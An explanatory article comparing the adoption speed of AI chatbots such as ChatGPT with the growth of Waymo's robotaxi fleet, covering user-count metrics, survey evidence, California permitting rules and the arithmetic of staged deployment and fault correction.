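# Adoption speed of AI products compared with robotaxi fleet growth

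## How AI products and robotaxis reach the public

Adoption means people starting to use a product, not just having access to it. Its speed differs greatly between artificial intelligence (AI) software that people use on a phone or computer and robotaxis, which are taxis that drive with nobody behind the wheel. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and about two months later the Swiss bank UBS put its monthly users at 100 million, according to Bove (2023), in *The A.I. revolution is here*. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, grew out of a Google project that began in 2009. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, as DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

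AI products are measured in users and robotaxi fleets in cars, but one car serves many riders. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported that Waymo provides more than half a million paid rides a week, or roughly 125 per car. Counting rides instead of cars narrows the gap with AI products but does not close it. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

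### How a chatbot reaches a new user

A new chatbot user needs an internet connection and a phone or computer, which most people who try one already have. The model, the trained program that produces the replies, runs in data centres on machines that all users share. The user's device sends the typed message there and displays the answer. Nobody has to build or deliver anything for each new user. The developer needs enough computing capacity for everyone using the chatbot at once, and when capacity runs short, it can slow the replies or turn people away for a while.

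ChatGPT started as a free web page. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. People first had to create an account, which takes a few minutes. In April 2024, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account (*Start using ChatGPT instantly*, 2024), so someone with a browser could start using it with a single click.

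### How a robotaxi service reaches a new rider

Riders get a robotaxi in a similar way, by downloading an app and requesting a car, but most of the work happens outside the app. A carmaker has to build the vehicle, and Waymo has to fit it with sensors and computers. Stumpf names Hyundai and Geely, the Chinese owner of the Zeekr brand, as the partners Waymo needs to grow. The cars also need depots where staff clean and charge them, and remote workers who can help when a car gets stuck. When California cleared Waymo to expand across six southern counties in August 2026, *Waymo Wins Approval for Six-County Southern California Expansion*, an article in the property trade publication The Registry, forecast new demand for depot, charging and industrial space.

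Before a launch in a new area, people also drive the routes by hand to map every street in detail, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the next steps. Engineers compare the software's driving in the new city with a proven baseline, look for local peculiarities, adjust the software where necessary and check the result on real roads and in simulation. Waymo says each new city turns up fewer peculiarities than the last. If so, this preparation should get shorter, though that is the company's judgement of its own product.

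Permission to operate is the best-documented step in bringing robotaxis to the public, at least in California, where two agencies must approve. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. For ordinary cars, each test phase must cover 50,000 miles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

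The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. It issues separate permits for service with and without a driver, and with and without fares. Under its *CPUC Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment* (2024), an applicant must also show that a representative car has operated on California roads for at least 30 days under the DMV's permit. The same guidance lets a company run any number of vehicles under one permit if it reports each addition within ten days. The Commission's permit therefore limits where and how a company may carry passengers, but not the size of its fleet. The DMV's new rules allow that agency to cap a fleet when public safety requires it.

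The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for Waymo's San Diego expansion. The DMV approved a larger operating area on 21 November 2025, and Waymo applied to the Commission on 28 January 2026. The local transit agency and its taxicab committee protested. In May the Commission's staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Approval came on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's. The wait was unusually long, as the staff had cleared Waymo's two previous expansions in about six and eight weeks.

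After receiving permission, Waymo opened San Diego to riders in stages. The company promised that expansion would be "gradual and guided by our safety framework" (Engadget, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). It said over the summer that driverless rides would begin with employees (Waymo, 2026). The first members of the public, drawn from a waiting list, rode on 1 September (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026). Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and Waymo admitted them gradually (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). On 14 October, anyone with the app could hail a car in San Diego (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). About two weeks later, Waymo was expanding its service area there and in four other places, by nearly 250 square miles in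 all (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

### Exposure, stages and correction

Comparing the two routes for safety takes four terms.

An exposure is one occasion on which a product could do harm, counted in a stated unit. The unit can be a conversation for a chatbot, and a ride or a mile driven for a robotaxi. Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025, according to its *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). Counting miles includes the risk to a pedestrian who crosses in front of an empty car on its way to a pick-up, which counting rides would miss. A ride is also more dangerous than a conversation, because a car can kill somebody in seconds and very few conversations carry a risk like that. Exposure counts therefore measure how many chances a fault has had to do harm, and the severity of the harm has to be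 judged separately.

A stage is a period in which exposure stays within a set limit, such as one city, one fleet size or one group of users. For example, Waymo spent six weeks in San Diego carrying only people from the waiting list. OpenAI gradually let people use ChatGPT without an account, but this option was still unavailable in most of Europe in 2026, according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*.

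The original launch of ChatGPT is harder to classify, but under the definition used here it was a step in a sequence and not a stage. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes OpenAI describing the launch as the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. The company said that lessons from releasing GPT-3, an earlier language model, and Codex, a model for writing computer code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. The steps in that sequence were successive models. ChatGPT had no waiting list to limit the number of users, and Bove notes that it reached a million in as little as five days.

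The observation interval is the time between one expansion of access and the next, when people can study the results. In San Diego, 43 days passed between the first public riders and the opening to everyone, and about two more weeks passed before the service expanded to a larger area. For ChatGPT, one could use the sixteen months between its launch and the first use without an account. That is far longer, but a long interval helps much less when the number of people exposed rises throughout. ChatGPT went from no users to more than 100 million a week in that time, by OpenAI's figures, without the company having to widen access.

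Correction time is the time from a faulty release to an effective fix, including both the time to notice the fault and the time to act on it. Suppose a new version of a chatbot starts to give wrong doses for a common medicine. User complaints reveal the pattern after six days, and the developer restores the old version on the seventh. The correction time is seven days, nearly all of it spent noticing the fault. Now suppose a software update makes robotaxis slow to yield at one type of crossing. The company spots the problem after two weeks and needs three more to write, test and install a fix, so the correction time is five weeks.

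Companies and regulators can also contain a fault before anyone fixes it. California's new rules let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out. This shortens the response only to dangers that somebody has already noticed.

### Why companies widen exposure in stages

The reason for going in stages is that testing misses things, and a fault that testing missed should come to light while few people are exposed to it. Simple arithmetic shows how easily a test can miss a rare fault. Take a driving error that occurs on average once in a million miles. A company that completes both of California's test phases has driven 100,000 miles. If the errors occur independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one is

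1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or just under 10%. More than nine times in ten the fault goes through to the public service. A fleet that gives half a million rides a week, at an assumed four miles each, would then commit the error about twice a week. The same holds for a chatbot. An error in one conversation per million would probably escape a test of 100,000 conversations, and if 100 million people then had one conversation each, about 100 of them would meet it.

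How much harm follows depends on how long the fault lasts. Roughly,

harmful events = fault rate × exposures per day × correction time in days.

Releasing a robotaxi service in stages reduces the harm from a fault by limiting the number of rides a day until the fault is corrected. Suppose a fault causes harm in one ride in 10,000 and takes 30 days to correct. It would cause about three harmful events in a stage limited to 1,000 rides a day, and about 210 at 70,000 rides a day, which is close to Waymo's volume in October 2026.

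The same calculation shows a weakness of small stages. If a fault affects only one ride in a million, a service of 1,000 rides a day will run for nearly three years on average before it occurs. No company would wait that long, so a small stage catches common faults but misses rare ones. It can also miss faults that depend on who the users are or where they live. For example, employees know how to behave in their own company's cars, and testing in a city without trams reveals little about how the cars handle tram tracks.

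Evidence that nobody planned to collect can still emerge between stages. San Francisco had a power cut in December 2025, after the DMV had approved Waymo's larger area but before the Commission had. San Diego's transit agency cited it in its protest as an example of how the cars could shut down or block streets and trolley tracks. The Commission's staff ruled that they could not consider the protest, but they later asked Waymo for more detail on two subjects, one of which was rider safety during disruptions. The Commission's letter does not link that request to the power cut, so the connection is only plausible. The dates do show that trouble in one city was on the record, and that Waymo had answered questions about that kind of trouble, before the first paying passenger got into a driverless car in another city.

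A product that gains 100 million users in two months may not leave its developer enough time between stages to see what went wrong and act on it. But correction could also be much faster, because heavy use reveals rare faults sooner and a developer that runs its model in data centres can replace it without recalling anything from users' homes. By the calculation above, if exposures per day rise a hundredfold, correction time has to fall to a hundredth for the same fault to do no more harm than before.

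## What the figure of 100 million users in two months measures

The claim that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months comes from an analyst note that UBS issued on 1 February 2023. UBS used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates how many people visit websites. Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January, with about 13 million using it on an average day. For December, UBS estimated about 57 million monthly users and six million daily users, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT May Be the Fastest Growing App in History*. Gizmodo asked UBS for the note and OpenAI about its users, but neither had replied when the article was published. Most people therefore know the estimate only from press reports, which do not explain how UBS estimated the number of users from visits.

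A monthly active user is somebody who used the product at least once in the month, so the 100 million includes people who tried ChatGPT for five minutes and never went back. Based on UBS's January figures, the average user visited on roughly four days that month, since 13 million visitors a day over 31 days adds up to about 400 million visits. In December the average was a little over three days.

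The estimate could be too high because counts of website visitors are often counts of browsers or devices, so someone with a phone and a laptop can appear twice. Gizmodo also noted that the site often showed a notice that it was at capacity, and visitors who saw only that notice may still have counted as users. But ChatGPT had no phone app yet, so website traffic missed little of its use. The same method would miss a lot today. ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes this gap partly to people moving to the app.

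### OpenAI's own count

OpenAI usually reports weekly active users, a stricter measure. By that count ChatGPT reached 100 million about a year after its launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

The two figures are consistent. If 13 million people used ChatGPT on an average day in January 2023, at most seven times as many, or 91 million, used it in an average week. At least 23 million must have used it in an average week for the month's total to reach 100 million, because January has just under four and a half weeks. By UBS's numbers, then, average weekly users were between 23 and 91 million, below the weekly figure that OpenAI reported late that year.

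Growth was much faster after 2023. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* collects press reports that put total users at 110 million in January 2024 and 350 million that December. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users for March 2025, the month it added a popular image generator, and 700 million for early August, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). The August figure covered every version of ChatGPT, including the free, company and university versions. The Keyword's *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users* gives 800 million for October 2025 and 900 million for February 2026.

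OpenAI was less precise about its next milestone. When it announced "more than one billion active users" in July 2026, it did not say whether it meant weekly or monthly users, and the number covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, as BNN Bloomberg pointed out. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), so it had a reason to announce a one-billion figure. The company later said that ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users in August. Its advertising business has since specified "more than 1 billion weekly active users" in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

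In late September OpenAI spoke of "our collective 1.2B weekly users", according to The News in Data. This "collective" total may have included people who used only Codex or another product. If so, part of the jump from one billion in August came from a wider definition. By early December the company was saying that ChatGPT itself had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

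An outside estimate supports the general size of these numbers. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. That is higher than the 900 million weekly users OpenAI had reported three months earlier, as a monthly count should be.

### Comparisons with other products

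Reports of the UBS note used Sensor Tower's data to compare ChatGPT's two months with about nine for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. UBS's analysts wrote that in 20 years they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. But the ranking of ChatGPT and TikTok depends on whether users are counted weekly or monthly. By OpenAI's weekly count, ChatGPT needed about a year to reach 100 million, longer than TikTok took. The News in Data plotted OpenAI's weekly figures against TikTok's monthly ones and found that TikTok had more users at the same age for about the first two and a half years. That comparison understates ChatGPT's users relative to TikTok's, because a monthly count for ChatGPT would have been higher throughout.

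By the time the products reached a billion users, the order had changed again. The times below are from the same article.

| Product | Months from launch to 1 billion | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 20 | Monthly users, by Meta's count, of an assistant inside apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram |
| Gemini | about 41 | Monthly users, by Google's count, with the clock starting at the launch of its forerunner, Bard |
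| ChatGPT | about 44 | Weekly users, by OpenAI's count |
| TikTok | 49 | Monthly users of the international app, including those it took over from Musical.ly in 2018 |
| Instagram | 92 | Monthly users |
| Facebook | 103 | Monthly users, with the clock starting when only Harvard students could join |

Meta AI and Gemini had a great advantage because Meta and Google could put them in front of people who already used their other products. Meta's figure of one billion users is the least informative in the table. Epoch AI pointed out that nobody outside the company can tell how many of those people meant to use the assistant and how many set it off once by accident. In Epoch's polling of Americans, Meta AI lagged far behind ChatGPT and Gemini, although Meta is strongest in other countries. Google's count also looks generous. Google announced 900 million monthly Gemini users in May 2026, when Sensor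 Tower's estimate was 662 million, though the two may define a user differently.

Pokémon Go, a mobile game, and Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, may have reached 100 million at least as fast as ChatGPT. The figure for Pokémon Go is 100 million downloads, as Epoch AI notes, and a person can download a game without ever playing it. Threads started from Instagram's user base, and despite its fast start it turned out to be "something of a dud", in the words of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

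Narayanan and Kapoor think a widely shared chart comparing ChatGPT's first 100 million users with those of other products is misleading. The chart includes Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which are of little use until a user's friends have joined; Spotify, which was invitation-only at first; and Netflix, which charged a subscription. ChatGPT was free and useful from the first day. In their view, the chart shows how many curious people will try a much-discussed app, and two months is too short for people to do anything harder, such as change how they work.

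The chart is poor evidence that AI spreads more easily than earlier technology in general. The comparison is unfair because ChatGPT is free, is useful without friends on it, and has no waiting list. But those features can help a product gain users faster, and its faults can reach those users faster too.

### Availability, use and intensity

Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a broader objection, based on the difference between adoption and availability, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company can release a product to the whole world in a day, but people need far longer to change their habits and workflows. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Because most people used it infrequently, they write, this came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

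Both numbers come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The economists added questions about AI to a regular online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, modelled on the US government's monthly labour force survey. The roughly 5,000 people who answered in August 2024 came from a commercial panel of some 15 million volunteers. The panel is not a random sample of the population, and people who join online panels may be more willing than others to try new software. The economists set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, and weighted the answers to match the government survey. This corrects for traits they can measure, but not for a general liking for technology. In slides from November 2025, *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) list selection on unobserved traits as the main potential concern.

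The survey defined generative AI and gave examples. People with jobs then answered two questions, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar question about use outside the job. 39.4% said yes to at least one. About 32% had used it in the previous week, and about 11% every day.

Bick and colleagues copied the wording of questions that the government had asked about computers since 1984, which let them compare the technologies at the same age. They started the clock at the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI had reached 39% of adults after about two years. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the PC 20% after three, the earliest point with data. Most of the lead over the PC came from use at home. At work, 28% of workers used generative AI after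 two years and 25% used PCs after three.

In The Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming suggests that generative AI spread faster than PCs because the first PCs were big and expensive, while generative AI relies on computers and internet connections that people already had. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the comparison leaves out hours of use, and that by some measures AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. That is possible, but they give no figure for the hours people spent on PCs in the 1980s.

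The objection depends on the estimate of work hours, which comes from a survey. Respondents reported how many days they had used AI for work in the past week and, in broad bands, how long they had used it on those days. For a worker who reported using it on some days, for 15 to 60 minutes each, the low estimate assumes 15 minutes on one day, and the high estimate assumes 59 minutes on every workday but one. Adding up everyone's low and high values separately gives the range of 0.5% to 3.5%.

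Narayanan and Kapoor explain the low share of work hours by infrequent use, but Bick and colleagues attribute it mostly to the 76% of workers who had not used AI for work at all that week. Dividing the 0.5–3.5% share by the remaining 24% suggests that those who did use AI spent between 2% and 15% of their working time with it, if they worked about the same hours as everyone else, and the upper part of that range is more than light use. Pairing 40% with 0.5–3.5% also mixes two populations, because the 40% includes students, retired people and workers who used AI only at home, whose use could not count towards a share of work hours. The matching figure is the 28% of workers who used AI for their jobs.

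The economists have since revised their estimate of the share of adults using generative AI in the third quarter of 2024 from 39.4% to 44.6%, so the original figure should not be compared with recent ones. In the revised series, the share reached 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). The share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period, as The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports. The objection still holds, though less strongly, because 45% of workers use AI for their jobs but it assists only about one work hour in sixteen.

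Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But of the particular tasks it covers, such as preparing a research report, fewer than 3% are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. Workers with at least six months' experience with AI used it for more of their tasks. This suggests that people use it more widely as they learn, though those who found it useful are also the most likely to have kept using it.

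Other surveys give different levels of use, and not all show growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks three surveys of use at work, two of which show continued growth and one a decline. Nearly 90% of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. The choice of what to count can matter even more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, found that at the end of 2025 about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. According to TechInformed, a third survey in the note estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A large employer that has adopted AI counts as only one firm in the 18% figure, but all its workers count towards the 78%, whether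 they use AI or not.

Epoch AI argues that, even with all this taken into account, AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Its researchers looked at how long US households took to adopt electricity, telephones, microwave ovens and other goods, and extended the trend to 2022. On that trend, a typical technology introduced in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of households and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

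The comparison has weak points, some of which Epoch acknowledges. It compares individuals with households. Epoch estimated the number of American users by multiplying OpenAI's worldwide count by the US share of visits to the website. And a household with electricity uses it all day, while a weekly user of ChatGPT may ask only one question. But the gap between two years and eight is wide enough that it would remain even with considerable error, or if the count started at GPT-3, two years before ChatGPT.

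Epoch's evidence on use per person is weaker. In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, had grown 50-fold across the company's systems since November 2023. The number of ChatGPT users grew only 2.5- to 3-fold in that time, so tokens per user may have risen as much as 20-fold. But Altman did not say which tokens he was counting, and longer answers from the model would raise the total even if people typed no more. The figure also includes use by other companies' software, which can process huge amounts of text that no person reads.

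More direct measures show slower growth. ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March, according to Epoch AI. In polls that Epoch ran with a partner, the share of registered US voters who used AI at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9% between the summer and November of that year. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If the company compared all new users with only those still active half a year later, some of that rise would come from less interested users leaving.

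The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Epoch has good evidence that an unusually large share of people began using AI regularly within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that AI still takes up a small part of most people's work. The second finding matters more for forecasting economic growth, since a tool that people open once a week changes little about how a firm runs.

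### Which measure matters for safety

Assessing safety requires counting exposures. A brief trial counts as a full exposure, even though it is weak adoption. A driving fault can injure someone on their only robotaxi ride as badly as it can injure a daily commuter, and a wrong answer can harm someone in their only chatbot conversation as badly as it can harm a regular user.

The best measure for faults of this kind is the number of conversations or messages. In August 2025, OpenAI said users were sending more than three billion messages a day, according to Newsio. That is about four a day for each of the 700 million weekly users. At that volume, an error in one message per million would occur about 3,000 times a day. A count of users cannot give this number, because someone who sends one message a week counts the same as someone who sends a hundred a day. The share of work hours cannot give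 it either, because it leaves out AI use at home.

Intensity of use matters more when the harm depends on long or repeated use. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Someone who asked it two questions was never exposed to that fault. Harm from emotional dependence on an AI companion, or from a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user's delusions, probably builds up in a similar way. The figure of 100 million users in January 2023 overstates how many people were at risk from such faults, because those users visited on an average of four days each.

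How much harm an exposure can do depends partly on what people use the product for. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and liability to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are costly. That may well be true of hospitals, but people also ask chatbots serious questions at home, where no regulator checks the answers. In Epoch AI's poll, 30% of those who had used AI in the past week had asked it for advice.

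Users can also start using a capability they already had access to without deciding to. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day, when people had to select them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose between quick and thinking modes automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that use of the thinking mode rose dramatically. A fault in the thinking models would have reached few people before that change and many after it, even though the number of people with access hardly changed.

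Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption mainly because people need time to learn how to benefit from a new product and avoid its risks. That slow learning is also a safety concern. Someone in their first week with a chatbot is less likely to know that it can invent a source or confidently state a wrong dose, so people may be least protected during the early trials that count least as adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They recall that when the internet arrived, high prices and slow connections held people back, and many had practised at work or at a friend's house before they went online at home. With AI, they write, "that buffer has been swept away".

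## How robotaxi fleets grew and what limited them

The need to build cars still slows the adoption of robotaxis. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, first opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, around Phoenix, Arizona. By May 2024 it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. Growth then became much faster. Waymo reported 250,000 a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in late March 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting website. Between those dates, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reported more than 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas.

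Safety recalls give the most exact counts of cars, because a company has to state how many vehicles a recall covers. Waymo had more than 2,000 cars in September 2025, and its recall that December covered 3,067. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported the next count, which FutureSearch gives as 3,871. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. These totals may include cars in testing or under repair, so the number carrying passengers on a given day is probably lower.

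| Date | Cars | Paid rides a week | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | 50,000 | – |
| April 2025 | – | 250,000 | – |
| September 2025 | over 2,000 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | over 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | – | 500,000 | – |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | – | – |
| October 2026 | about 4,000 | – | 15 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | over 500,000 | 15 |

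Waymo's public ride figure has not changed since March. Alphabet gave no weekly number in its July and October results, and on 17 November a Waymo spokesperson still said "over half a million trips each week". FutureSearch thinks the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, mainly because Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November.

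Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission point to the lower part of that range. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous weekly peak of 330,400, in April. Waymo announced a total of 500,000 weekly rides in late March. Subtracting California's April peak leaves roughly 170,000 a week outside the state. Had that number stayed the same, the September total would have been about 527,000 a week. To reach 700,000, rides outside California would have had to double in six months. New cities make this possible, but rides there would have had to grow far faster than in California.

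Waymo is well behind its own target. In December 2025 it said it was "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. At about 125 rides per car per week, that would take 8,000 cars. Waymo reportedly wanted that many by the end of the year, as a step towards 20,000 at the end of 2027 (Collins, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). The plan comes from unnamed people whom DiMauro interviewed, and Waymo had not confirmed it when the reports appeared. Waymo added about 600 cars between the June and November recalls and would have to add about 3,500 in the last six weeks of the year to reach 8,000, so it will almost certainly miss both the ride and fleet targets.

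Other operators' totals are hard to compare with Waymo's because they count different things. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was not far behind Waymo in late 2025. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of that year, an average of about 240,000 a week. Its cumulative total of 17 million rides by that November includes rides from years when staff sat in many of the cars. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its service in the San Francisco Bay Area began with a person behind the wheel, and rides with someone in the driver's seat are not robotaxi rides. These figures are a year or more old, so they are a poor guide to who is ahead now, but they show that Apollo Go, like Waymo, took many years to reach a few hundred thousand rides a week.

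### Cars and money

In *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, Herger (2026) takes the view that Waymo mainly needs vehicles to expand worldwide. The blog post lists about a dozen more American cities and ten foreign countries in the company's plans. The recall counts partly support Herger's view. Waymo added up to 350 cars a month in the last quarter of 2025, but only about 130 a month in the first half of 2026 and about 120 a month from June to November.

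The slowdown came while Waymo was introducing a new vehicle, the Ojai, a van made by Zeekr. The California DMV approved the Ojai for driverless use in November 2025, but the California Public Utilities Commission did not allow it in Waymo's driverless passenger service until August 2026, in the same letter that cleared the company's San Diego expansion. Waymo therefore could not use the van for that service in its largest market for nearly nine months. Some of the apparent shortage of cars in 2026 was probably due to this wait for permission to carry passengers. Another model, from Hyundai, was due to join the fleet in December, according to FutureSearch.

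In California, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half, and the share of all miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. A shortage of cars does not explain this, because if riders had been waiting for cars, more driving should have produced more rides. Hubbard offers three possible explanations, which could all be true: the fleet had grown faster than demand, cars were driving in areas that Waymo was preparing to open, and a long pause in freeway service had left cars in the wrong places. Only the first would mean that Waymo was running short of customers, and the 24% increase in weekly rides in September is evidence against that explanation.

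Money has become easier to get. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, cites a Bloomberg report that the loan's interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That adds about $260 million a year in interest compared with borrowing at the benchmark, so the lenders evidently saw a real risk that they would not be repaid.

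The loan alone comes to about $310,000 for each of the 16,000 cars Waymo reportedly wants to add. That is probably more than a finished car costs, although Waymo also has to pay for depots and staff. A lack of money is unlikely to limit the fleet in 2027. It may well have limited the fleet earlier, since reports of the fivefold expansion appeared less than two weeks after the loan.

### New cities, depots and remote staff

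Mapping and testing delay the first ride in each new city, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also lists closed-course trials among the preparations. This work does not seem to have limited Waymo's total rides much, because the company can prepare many cities at once. Waymo went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 in October, while its public ride figure rose by only about a quarter. Most of its rides still come from places it mapped years ago.

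A wider service area is also a poor guide to how much people ride. Waymo's California filing for the third quarter covers 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. The number of rides in each tract is confidential, and as Hubbard points out, the longer list is more a record of where Waymo may operate than of where people rode.

Remote staff are a running cost that grows with the fleet. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. They made 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, so the extra empty driving also needed extra help. If that rate holds in other states, the 6 million miles a week that Waymo's cars drove in November led to about 29,000 stops a week. A fleet of 20,000 cars that each drove as far as today's would make about 130,000 stops a week.

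California's rules limit how much a company can save on these staff. Remote assistants must hold a driver's licence, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. The California DMV also requires companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Even so, a company can usually hire and train people faster than a carmaker can build cars, and better software should reduce the number of stops. It is harder to judge how much depots limit growth. A fleet five times as large needs about five times the parking and charging space, and a new high-power electricity connection can take longer than hiring or mapping.

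### California's permits

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* prohibits a company from deploying driverless cars on public roads until the DMV has approved its application. Besides completing the two test phases of 50,000 miles each, the company now has to submit a "safety case", a document that sets out the evidence that the car is safe. After the DMV's approval, the company must complete the 30 days of driving on California roads and apply to the Public Utilities Commission. That application must include a plan for keeping passengers safe.

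The safety case must cover at least 14 subjects, and the DMV judges its substance, sometimes with outside experts. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), another law firm's summary, points out that the rules do not define this term. The DMV therefore has a great deal of discretion. Companies also need its approval for seven kinds of later change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and each can require further mileage and paperwork.

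The minimum mileage itself delays a serious operator very little. Fifty cars each driving 1,000 miles a week would complete either test phase in a week. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than 300 times the requirement for both phases together. The required mileage is also weak evidence of safety. Sidley cites research that demonstrating a driverless car's safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. California is the only state that requires a fixed number of test miles for a permit.

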